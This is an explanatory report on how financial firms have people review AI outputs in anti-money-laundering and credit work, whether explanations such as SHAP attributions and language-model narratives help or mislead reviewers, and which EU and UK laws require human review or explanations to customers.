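# Human review of AI outputs in compliance work, and whether explainable AI reduces it

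## What does it mean to check an AI output, and what can an AI system explain?

In human review of AI outputs, a person examines what an AI system has produced and accepts, changes or rejects it, before or after it takes effect. Banks, insurers, auditors and law firms use it in compliance work, the work they do to meet legal and regulatory duties, such as screening payments for money laundering or deciding credit applications. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey of 628 firms, vendors and regulators, found that 57% of financial firms were already piloting or using AI for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling.

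Explainable AI covers methods that show people why an AI system produced an output, and models simple enough to read directly. Seeing the reasons is meant to help reviewers spend less time or make fewer mistakes, but it could also lead them to check less or to accept more outputs, including wrong ones. Any of these effects can occur without the others.

### From score to report

In an invented example, a customer has held a bank account for eleven years. In one week, several large payments arrive, nearly all the money leaves within hours, and part of it goes to a country that has never appeared on the account. A model gives the customer a score of 0.60. The bank investigates everything above 0.50, so the case becomes an alert, which is a case that a monitoring system flags for a person to investigate.

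*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system of this kind at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. It looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. The system turns each customer's records into 280 numbers, such as the ratio of money in to money out over the past 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. A model built from many small decision trees converts those numbers into a probability that the customer is a mule. It scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, of which the analysts can review about 100. OCBC set its alert threshold at 0.8, which gave the best balance between false alarms and missed mules and kept the queue within the analysts' capacity. (The invented customer, at 0.60, would not have reached an analyst there.) For each alert, the software works out which inputs pushed the score up or down, and a language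 model turns the ten with the largest effect into a short narrative for the analyst.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) lists three options for the analyst's first pass, which are to dismiss the alert, keep watching the customer, or escalate to a full investigation. The analyst decides by checking the transactions, the customer's file and any earlier cases. The file might hold a contract for a flat abroad that explains the payments, so the analyst dismisses the alert, but if nothing in the file accounts for them, the analyst escalates.

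FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the federal bank regulators' manual for their examiners, describes what happens next in the United States. Investigators typically pass their findings to a final decision maker, a person or committee with authority to file a suspicious activity report. A software flag alone does not make activity suspicious, since a property sale, an inheritance or a gift can trigger one. The 30-day filing period begins only once a review has found the activity suspicious. The bank does not have to establish that a crime took place, and the manual describes the decision to file as "an inherently subjective judgment".

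It is hard to say when an AI output is right. Whether the money was criminal is for the police to establish, and the answer may never come out. Two competent analysts can also disagree about whether the activity was suspicious enough to report. Zhang and colleagues took their training labels from police seizure orders and analysts' own verdicts. They measure success in production by the share of reviewed alerts that analysts confirm, which was 89%, a big improvement on 61% under the old rules. But analysts decide whether to confirm an alert after reading the system's narrative, so more persuasive narratives could raise the rate even if the system found no more mules. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that narratives may influence analysts' judgement, but the confirmation rate does not show how much of the improvement comes from that influence and how much from better detection.

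Closed alerts are even harder to learn from. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, and the banking regulators jointly stated that banks don't have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. There may therefore be little record of why an analyst closed a case.

### Where a person can step in

At OCBC a person decides on every alert, but analysts see at most half of one per cent of the cases scored each week. A score of 0.3 is also an output, and in practice nobody reviews cases that score this low. In back-tests on cases with known outcomes, roughly one mule in five scored below the alert threshold. Having a person approve every output is practical only where outputs are few and each one matters a good deal, as with audit reports.

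A firm can instead let most outputs through and send people only the exceptions. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested such a rule on synthetic mobile-money data. A conventional classifier scored the transactions, and a language-model agent (a language model that calls up evidence through a fixed set of tools) then investigated 60 of the uncertain ones and gave a verdict with written reasons. The rule sent a case to a person if the agent contradicted the classifier and the classifier's score was either at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. Two cases qualified, and the agent had got both wrong. But such a rule misses any error that doesn't meet its criteria, and 19 of the other 58 verdicts were also wrong and would have taken effect. Sharma also devised the rule after looking at the same 60 cases, so even this result probably overstates how well the rule works.

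Sampling happens later, when reviewers judge some finished cases again. This lets the firm estimate how many errors there are, but doesn't stop them from taking effect. In *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of banks, expects experts to rate a sample of alerts when a bank brings in a new monitoring system. Like the analysts' queue, a sample drawn only from alerts leaves out cases the system didn't flag. The remedy is below-the-line testing, in which the firm temporarily lowers the alert threshold and reviews the additional cases flagged.

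Finally, people can monitor the system as a whole instead of reviewing individual cases. They test whether the model still performs well on recent data, whether its inputs are complete, and whether its alerts cover the crimes the bank worries about. The Wolfsberg Group divides this work between model validators, compliance staff and auditors, and complains that their work overlaps so much that approving a new model takes months when it should take weeks. Banks have an interest in lighter oversight, but the complaint may still be fair.

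### What each kind of explanation tells the analyst

Explanation was hardly a topic under the older systems. A rule such as "more than N transfers to new payees within T days" is a directly readable model, meaning the analyst can trace by hand how the inputs led to the alert. Short scorecards and small decision trees are also directly readable. The Wolfsberg Group describes the trigger in a rules-based system as clear but blunt. OCBC's figures seem to support the claim that it is blunt, but they don't show that readable models have to do worse, because the comparison was with five existing rule-based reports, not the best readable model someone could build.

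For models that nobody can trace by hand, the usual substitute is a **feature attribution**, which states how much each input raised or lowered the score. For the invented customer it might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

| | Effect on score |
| --- | --- |
| Base score | 0.10 |
| Rapid in-and-out transfers | +0.35 |
| New counterparty country | +0.20 |
| Long-standing customer | −0.05 |
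| Total | 0.60 |

The base is the model's average output, before it takes into account anything specific to this customer. The most common method for dividing the rest of the score among the inputs is SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. SHAP measures how much the score changes when an input is added to those already included, averages that change over every order in which the inputs could be added, and assigns the average to that input.

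The analyst learns that the in-and-out transfers contributed most to the score, but not whether anyone laundered money. If the customer really was buying a flat abroad, the transfers, the score and the attribution would all be the same, because the sale contract was not among the model's inputs and an attribution can't supply evidence the model never had. An attribution can still expose a bad reason for a score. At OCBC, the most influential input overall was the customer's age, with older customers scoring as riskier, and a reviewer might well want to question that.

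The units can mislead too. The table simplifies by adding up probabilities. TreeSHAP, the version that OCBC uses, adds up log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1−p)). On that scale the customer's score rises from −2.20 to 0.41, so the contributions have to sum to about 2.6. Zhang and colleagues quote a contribution of +0.34 for a sudden rise in incoming money, which an analyst could easily read as 34 percentage points. It actually raises a probability of 0.10 by about 3.5 points and a probability of 0.50 by about 8. OCBC's analysts found the raw charts slow to work through, so the bank added narratives.

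Heatmaps apply the same idea to images and documents, colouring the parts that affected the output most. On a scanned passport, a heatmap might colour the photograph. The reviewer then knows where to look, but still has to work out what, if anything, is wrong there.

A **counterfactual** states what would have to change for the output to change. Take away the in-and-out transfers and the customer's score falls to 0.25; take away the new country instead and it falls to 0.40. Either is below the threshold of 0.50, so the alert depended on both facts, and an innocent explanation for one of them may be enough to reconsider it. (The subtraction works only because the example is so simple. In a real model the effect of one input usually depends on the others, and someone has to run the model again with the changed facts.)

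Written rationales, such as those Sharma's agent produces, are reasons in ordinary language that a language model gives for its own output. The narratives at OCBC look much the same to a reader, but there the language model describes a score that another model computed. Both kinds are easy to read and reuse. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) proposes attaching to each alert a compact explanation that combines the three largest attributions, the account's departure from its own 30-day pattern, and signals from anomaly detectors. The explanation is meant to go directly into the report to the authorities. An analyst who files that text has adopted the model's grounds for suspicion, whether or not the analyst checked them.

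Citations give the analyst specific records to check. Torres and colleagues require their system to tie each important claim to an identified record, such as a policy passage or a set of transactions, and to list contradicting and missing evidence separately. On synthetic data, the system scored 0.98 for the validity of its citations and 0.88 for whether the evidence supported the claims, so a citation can be genuine without supporting the claim it is attached to.

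A confidence score is the shortest explanation an AI system can give. Scores are calibrated if, for example, cases scored at 0.8 turn out positive about 80% of the time. OCBC's model came close for cases above its threshold, with an average gap of 0.021 between predicted and observed rates. Calibrated scores help an analyst order the queue, but they don't show which two of ten cases scored at 0.8 are the false alarms. Language models may not signal doubt even when they can. Sharma's agent could have answered "escalate" in any of its 60 investigations and never did.

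### Faithful explanations of wrong outputs

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, rather than just giving a plausible story. Torres and colleagues test this by changing a fact that the explanation presents as decisive, which should change the recommendation, and by removing a piece of evidence, which the rationale should then no longer cite. Their best system scored 0.76 on this measure, again on synthetic data. Explanations can also be unfaithful in more ordinary ways. When OCBC compared three language models as narrators, one common fault was exaggerating attribution values, occasionally by a factor of ten.

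Faithfulness has no bearing on whether the output was correct. One of Sharma's cases was a withdrawal of 411,566.70, sent to a destination that had received money from nine different senders. The classifier put the probability of fraud at 0.677. The agent called that score the strongest evidence and noted that the nine senders looked suspicious, but wrongly concluded that there was no fraud, because the most similar legitimate transaction on file was closer than the most similar fraudulent one. It gave this same reason in all eight cases where it departed from the classifier, which suggests that the distances were driving its verdicts, though a transcript alone can't prove it. Six of those eight departures turned a correct decision into a wrong one. Overall the agent was right in 39 cases, while treating every classifier score above 0.5 as fraud would have been right in 43.

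The weak step is stated in that rationale, so a careful reviewer could have used it to catch the mistake, but a hurried reviewer would have seen a tidy argument for closing the case.

### One hundred alerts

Suppose an AI system recommends "report" or "close" on each of 100 alerts and is right on 90. A reviewer accepts or rejects each recommendation. Because there are only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer.

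| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right outputs accepted (of 90) | 80 | 88 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 10) | 5 | 8 |
| Errors caught (of 10) | 5 | 2 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 85 | 90 |

With explanations, the reviewer made 90 correct decisions out of 100, five more than without them. But the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects, fell from 50% to 20%. A firm that measured only accuracy would call the explanations a success, even though a reviewer who approved all 100 recommendations unread would also have made 90 correct decisions.

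Reliance means acting on an AI output. It is appropriate when the person accepts a right output or rejects a wrong one. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. In this example, overreliance rose from 5 cases to 8, and underreliance fell from 10 to 2. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often a person follows the AI from how well the person can tell one situation from another. The reviewer here followed the AI more often, 96 times instead of 85, but the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs, a rough measure of telling them apart, shrank from 39 percentage points to 18. Experiments are needed to show whether explanations have this effect on real people.

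Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to miss what the system did not flag, despite contrary evidence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists it with complacency among the causes of overreliance. Overreliance can also occur without automation bias. By definition, an analyst who accepts a wrong recommendation has overrelied, even after searching the file properly and finding nothing against it.

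Raees and Papangelis also warn against measuring reliance by agreement with the AI, because a person may have reached the same answer alone. Researchers therefore often ask people for a judgement before and after showing them the AI's advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes one measure that uses both judgements. It takes the cases where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right, and calculates the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer. At OCBC, the narrative arrives with the alert, so there is no earlier judgement to compare with.

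The 100-alert table doesn't include the reviewer's effort. At 20 minutes per alert, a planning assumption in the Rwandan proposal, the reviewer would need about 33 hours. Explanations might halve that time without changing any number in the table, or they might change only what the reviewer reads during those hours. Decision time also doesn't necessarily reflect the time and effort needed to verify an output, because an analyst can close an alert in two minutes without establishing whether the output is right. OCBC's analysts said that the narratives let them judge sooner whether a prediction was plausible. In the invented customer's case, the bank would still have to find the sale contract to establish whether the output was right.

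## How much human review do firms keep, and what reasons do they give?

OCBC assigns a person to every alert, but one bank is a poor guide to what others do. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October 2026, provides better evidence. It is a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), an article on a technology news site, reports that 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Only 105 completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about AI agents, meaning software that can carry out the steps of a task as well as answer questions.

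Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. The share of all 196 firms with agents was probably below 80%, because firms with a lot of AI have more reason to finish a long questionnaire about it. It was probably above 43%, which would be the share if none of the other 91 firms had an agent.

### What firms let agents do

The survey sorted agents by how much they may do alone. The numbers of firms below are calculated from the percentages.

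| What the agent may do | Share of the 105 firms | Firms (approx.) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support a person's decision | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with some autonomy, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

A firm can appear in several rows. Nearly half the firms had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, a description that doesn't require anyone to look at each action. People may have exercised their judgement once, when they wrote the rules. So although the 2% got most of the attention, the table doesn't show that the other 98% have a person check whatever their agents do. The table also counts firms, not agents, so a bank with one rule-bound agent and three hundred that only make suggestions counts once in each of the first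 two rows. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, says most deployed agents recommend actions while people decide and execute. That can be true even though so many firms also have an agent that acts.

Firms are much more consistent about which tasks they withhold from AI agents. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to within the coming year. More firms used them for automated messages to customers, with 16% already doing so and 34% either doing so or planning to. Agents were most common in office productivity and coding, where a mistake is less likely to reach a customer directly.

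These answers cover only agents. A conventional model that scores loan applications and automatically approves the good ones may not count as an agent, so a lender could approve thousands of loans a week without review and still report that no agent approves customer outcomes. The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), asked about automated decisions more generally. Its 118 firms reported that 55% of their AI use cases involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the system could make a range of decisions alone but was designed to involve a person in critical or ambiguous ones. Firms described 2% of all use cases as fully autonomous.

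Both editions contain a figure of 2% for the most autonomous systems, but this doesn't show that nothing changed in two years, because the 2024 figure is a share of use cases and the 2026 figure is a share of firms. The share of respondents using AI was 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, but Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that this comparison also needs care, because both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed.

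Surveys elsewhere give quite different figures for agents. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's global survey put adoption at 52% of financial firms, but more than half of those were still running pilots. Hong Kong's securities regulator questioned 20 large institutions in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* (2026), a Chinese-language news article, reports that 30% of them (six institutions) were using agents in their business and another 25% were piloting them. The results must differ partly because of who answered and what they took "agent" to mean, so none of the three figures reliably measures how much work people have handed over.

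### Approval beforehand, monitoring afterwards

Human approval seems to be more common than monitoring. Lewis Silkin lists it among the controls that firms widely reported, along with review before deployment and due diligence on vendors. According to DIGIT, only around half of the firms had each of the following: ongoing monitoring, periodic reviews of systems, and tests for data leakage. By contrast, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards.

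"Human approval" is ambiguous here. Legal 500 describes the same gap as one between data-risk controls before deployment and monitoring and review afterwards. On that description, approval could mean a manager signing off a new system before launch rather than an analyst deciding whether to close an alert. A firm could vet a system carefully before launch and never have an analyst review its alerts. The agent figures are therefore better evidence about the review of individual outputs, despite the problems described above.

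Human reviewers can't make up for weak monitoring of a model. If criminals change their methods and a money-laundering model starts giving their activity low scores, analysts never see those cases, however well they handle the alerts they do get.

### How well firms understand what they review

A reviewer who questions an output is much more likely to find someone at the firm who can explain it if the firm built the system itself. In the 2026 survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems developed in-house, compared with 24% for third-party systems, Lewis Silkin reports. For highly material third-party systems, the ones that matter most to the business, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts, according to Legal 500.

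Firms also buy a large share of their most important systems. Third parties supplied 39% of all reported AI systems but 53% of those rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. Ten respondents accounted for 62% of the highly material systems, so the 53% figure reflects the purchases of a few very large institutions more than those of a typical firm. In 2024, third parties already supplied 64% of the use cases in risk and compliance, about twice the share across all business areas.

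When the 2024 edition asked firms how well they understood the AI they used overall, 46% said partially and 34% said completely. The Bank attributed the gaps in understanding largely to third-party models. The 2026 edition asked about in-house and external systems separately, so the two sets of answers can't show whether understanding has improved. I am also suspicious of the 34%, because a firm can sincerely claim complete understanding when it doesn't know what it is missing.

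In 2024, 81% of the firms using AI employed some explainability method. The most common were feature importance (72%), which ranks a model's inputs by their overall influence, and SHAP (64%). These figures don't measure whether the explanations reached a reviewer. A firm whose data scientists ran SHAP once while testing a model would count the same as OCBC, which sends an explanation with every alert. Language models and other foundation models made up 17% of use cases in 2024, while generative AI made up 56% of reported systems in 2026. The categories differ slightly, but the increase is hard to doubt, and a method that divides a score among 280 numbered inputs has no obvious equivalent for explaining a drafted letter.

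### Why firms keep a person

Firms' reasons are scattered across what they rank as risks, how they assign blame and what they tell regulators in private.

The most straightforward reason is accountability. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA holds the firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance whether they built the AI or bought it. A firm that will be held responsible for a decision has good reason to let its own employee make it. But in the Cambridge survey, only 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors wanted primary responsibility to rest with the regulated institution, compared with 38% of regulators. Firms and vendors most often preferred to settle responsibility case by case.

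Responsibility is also spread out within firms. In the Bank's 2024 survey, most firms named at least three people or bodies as accountable for AI use cases and their outputs. Executive leadership was named by 72% of firms, developers and data scientists by 64%, and business users by 57%. An analyst's approval gives such a firm one identifiable person to name as responsible, which is useful to the firm even if the analyst rarely catches an error.

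Firms, vendors and regulators share a concern about errors, which is one reason to keep human review. In the Cambridge survey, 70% of financial firms, 67% of vendors and 70% of regulators counted invented or unreliable outputs among the top risks. Loss of human oversight worried 55% of firms and 51% of vendors. At most 352 firms and 146 vendors answered, so the four-point gap could easily be chance, and there is little sign here that vendors care less about oversight than firms do. Vendors, which are often the critical third parties that firms depend on, worried less about that dependence than regulators did (23% against 43%).

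A smaller share of regulators (42%) than of firms worried about losing human oversight. Firms may worry more because they see for themselves that reviewers are falling behind. The Cambridge Centre argues that this is already happening in software engineering, where AI produces code faster than people can check it by hand. But the survey's category also covered "collective forgetting", so some firms may have chosen it because they feared their staff would lose skills, not because they thought anyone had stopped checking.

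Supervisors' expectations came up at three roundtables that the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025, under a rule that kept speakers anonymous. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) attributes the caution of risk departments partly to a shortage of AI skills and partly to a wish to fully demonstrate compliance. Human review helps with the second because a bank can show an examiner who decided each case, when, and what they decided, which is much easier than showing how a language model turned its inputs into an answer.

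Several participants nevertheless doubted that firms could keep validating complex models by understanding their inner workings, and the rise of agents led participants to also question having a "human in the loop". Several wanted firms to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what systems may do. Firms could save money this way, though that doesn't make them wrong. A bigger difficulty is that only around half of the firms in the 2026 survey reported ongoing monitoring, so many would be replacing a familiar control with one they had not yet built.

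Hong Kong's securities regulator wants firms to match controls to an AI application's permissions and potential impact, and does not require human approval of every output or action, HK01 reports. A firm there that has someone approve everything does so by choice or to comply with another rule.

Review can also leave an audit trail, a record that lets an outsider reconstruct who decided what and why. The FCA found gaps in this area at some firms that had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). It also asked firms for meaningful oversight instead of box-ticking. A firm can keep a record without providing that oversight. For example, a log that records only "approved, 14:32" shows an auditor that somebody clicked a button, but not what the reviewer looked at.

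Opacity is also a concern. In the Cambridge survey, 56% of regulators named opaque models and a lack of explainability among the top risks. In the 2026 UK survey, 34% of respondents cited limited transparency as a constraint on using third-party AI. A firm that can't inspect a vendor's model can still have someone check the model's outputs.

### What a reported review step is worth

The 2026 UK survey was voluntary, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), a notice the law firm Burges Salmon published when the survey opened. Firms embarrassed by their controls could decline to take part. Those that took part were answering the authorities that supervise them, so they had a reason to describe their controls generously, even if the published results name no firms.

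The respondents in all these surveys also come from finance or its suppliers and regulators. Law firms and auditors often review whole documents rather than a queue of scored cases, and may well read a far larger share of their systems' output. The closest evidence on legal work is the 2024 finding that foundation models made up 29% of AI use cases in financial firms' legal departments, more than in any other business area. Lawyers there were probably checking generated text while most of their colleagues were still checking scores, but the finding doesn't show how thoroughly they checked it.

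Even honest survey answers would leave out the most important thing, which is whether the review works. A bank whose analysts caught half the errors and a bank whose analysts approved everything unread would both truthfully report that a person reviews every recommendation. A survey can establish that a firm has a review step, but testing whether it works requires comparing the reviewers' decisions with known correct answers.

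In 2024, 88% of firms using AI tracked their models' accuracy or related statistics, 74% tracked operational efficiency and 72% tracked whether the model remained robust and stable. These measures don't show whether reviewers read the outputs they approve, because approving every output unread would not make a model less accurate or stable and would probably improve the efficiency figures.

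## Which laws require a person to check, and which require an explanation?

Human review helps a firm show its supervisor who took each decision, but most of the main rules in Europe and the United States let a firm automate decisions on certain conditions. Where these rules require an explanation, the firm must usually give it to the customer, not to the reviewer. A firm can comply with a duty to review and still break a duty to explain, or the reverse.

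Marta, an invented applicant, asks a bank for a loan of €10,000. A model estimates a 14% chance that she will default, and the bank refuses anyone above 10%. Two late payments last year raised her estimate the most, followed by her short time in her current job. Without the late payments, the estimate would have been 8%, and she would have got the loan. Her previous bank caused both late payments by mishandling a direct debit, but the model's inputs don't include that information.

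### Refusals that go out automatically

If nobody at the bank looks at Marta's application, the main EU rule that applies is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the GDPR's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

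A bank may still automate the decision if that is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. A bank relying on contract or consent must let Marta obtain the intervention of a person, put her side of the story and contest the refusal. Where one of those two exceptions holds, a bank can refuse thousands of applicants automatically, as long as a person is available to those who object. (Showing that automation is necessary for a contract is harder than showing that it is cheaper.)

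The bank could instead avoid Article 22 by involving a person in every decision. Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token gesture isn't enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A loan officer who sees only "14%, refuse" and clicks a button fails this test, even with full power to overrule the model. An officer who reads Marta's file, asks about the late payments and is free to approve the loan passes it, whichever way the decision goes. The test doesn't set a minimum time per case or a minimum number of overrides. If an officer never disagrees with the model, that could be because the officer is rubber-stamping its decisions or because the model is very good.

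In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union made nominal human review less useful to lenders. Case C-634/21 concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had contributed to the refusal of a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. If only the lender's step counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the agency had arrived at the score. The same reasoning suggests that a bank officer's review shouldn't make a decision count as human if the officer nearly always follows the bank's own model, but the Court did not have to decide that.

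In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the test into statute. A decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act also makes automation easier, because a UK lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions unless the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. The lender must still give the applicant information about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and have a person intervene if she asks.

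### What Marta can find out

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a person to meaningful information about the logic involved in a solely automated decision about them. The Court of Justice explained this requirement in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be.

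That last suggestion is a counterfactual, such as telling Marta that the bank would have lent to her without the two late payments. A chart of SHAP values in log-odds might well fail the Court's standard because few applicants could understand it. The words "actually applied" also seem to require a faithful explanation. A persuasive letter from a language model blaming Marta's income would not comply, even if it satisfied her. If the company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

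The right is strongest when no person at the bank made the decision. Article 15 guarantees this information "at least" for decisions that fall under Article 22, so a bank that adds genuine review may have to explain less to Marta than a bank that automates everything. A lender could therefore keep a reviewer partly to limit what it has to disclose.

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, closes part of this gap. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a firm takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right would still apply if a loan officer made the final decision. Marta could ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it had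 legal or similarly significant effects and she believed it had harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, published an analysis arguing that the GDPR may limit Article 86's practical impact. That is a fair assessment for fully automated refusals. But the GDPR right is weakest when an officer took part in the refusal, and Article 86 could add a good deal in those cases.

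How much it adds depends on what counts as a "main element", which the article does not define. "Your payment history" might qualify, but Marta could do much more with the dates of the two late payments. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, the bank would have to give Marta the dates or something equally specific.

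### The people who oversee the system

The AI Act's human oversight duties are separate from Article 86 and begin with the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

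The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the firms that use such systems. Marta's bank would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to tell her that it was using a high-risk system, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A bank that follows the EU's financial rules on internal governance automatically satisfies the Act's duty to monitor the system, but not the duty to assign competent people.

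Article 14 mentions explanations only as a possible aid, giving "interpretation tools" as an example of what could help an overseer read the output correctly. Such a tool is for the loan officer, while Article 86 is for Marta, and one explanation may not work for both. An officer trained to read attributions might learn a lot from a chart that means nothing to Marta. A one-line reason might be enough for her to contest the refusal but too little for the officer to check it.

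Article 14 does not require a person to approve every credit decision. It does require case-by-case checks for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so Marta's bank might comply by having staff monitor the system's overall behaviour and pull out doubtful applications. But staff who see only weekly totals could hardly reverse the output "in any particular situation", so the bank would need some way to get individual cases to them.

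A regulator would find it difficult to test whether any of this worked. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is still no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. Awareness of the bias also doesn't ensure careful review, since a loan officer could pass a quiz on it and still approve forty outputs unread the same day. The provider can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides how much time the officer has for each application.

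### Credit scoring is high-risk, but fraud detection usually isn't

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores. According to Recital 58 in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these systems affect access to money and to essentials such as housing, electricity and telecommunications. They can also repeat historical discrimination, for example by ethnic origin, sex, disability or age.

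In Springlex, an online copy of the Act, the Annex exempts systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The recital exempts only those that EU law provides for, and it doesn't explain why fraud detection should be treated differently. Legislators may not have wanted to burden tools that other laws push banks to use, and fraud also harms people. But if a fraud model leads a bank to freeze someone's account, that person may be unable to pay the rent, which is as serious as being refused a loan.

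The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would apply the exception only if fraud detection is the system's main intended purpose, according to *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a summary by the law firm William Fry. Anti-money-laundering systems would not ordinarily be high-risk either, unless a firm also intends them to help evaluate creditworthiness. On that reading, a European bank could run a mule-detection system like OCBC's without any duty under Articles 14, 26 or 86. It would probably have such duties if it also intended the system to score loan applicants.

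The line can also produce odd results for borrowers. William Fry reports that a system used solely for pricing is not high-risk under the credit heading. A model that refused Marta a loan would be high-risk, but a separate model that only set her interest rate would not be, even if the rate was so high that she turned down the loan. The rules are stricter for life and health insurance, where both risk assessment and pricing are high-risk and there is no equivalent exception for fraud detection.

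Adding a reviewer would not take the bank's credit model out of the high-risk class. The Act exempts some systems in the Annex, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. But Hogan Lovells, another law firm, notes that under the draft guidelines human oversight alone doesn't exempt a system, and a system that profiles people can't be exempt. Scoring creditworthiness is a standard example of profiling, so Marta's bank would have little chance of qualifying.

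### A stricter rule for money laundering

The EU has a separate and stricter rule for some anti-money-laundering decisions. Article 76 of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, allows firms to use automated processes or AI to make decisions on certain conditions. It requires "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate when a firm decides to accept, refuse or drop a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to change how closely it checks a customer. The customer must also be able to obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it.

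A bank must both have someone examine each of these decisions and explain it to the customer, and doing one well does not remove the need for the other. The Regulation makes an exception to the customer's right to an explanation for reports of suspicious activity, since explaining one would warn the suspect. The analyst may still see a full explanation in those cases.

The Regulation applies from July 2027. Its list of decisions that need a person doesn't include dismissing an alert, so a bank might be able to close low-scoring alerts automatically without breaching this condition. The bank would still have to follow the Regulation's other rules on examining suspicious transactions, and wrongly closing an alert could breach those.

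### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the AI Omnibus and published that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The stated reasons include delays to the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow. Articles 14 and 26 are among the postponed rules, so in December 2026 Marta's bank does not yet have to comply with either.

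Whether Article 86 applies yet is less clear. The Omnibus postpones three sections of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Act's remaining provisions have applied since 2 August 2026. Marta could therefore argue that she already has a right to an explanation. The bank could reply that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the rule classifying systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections.

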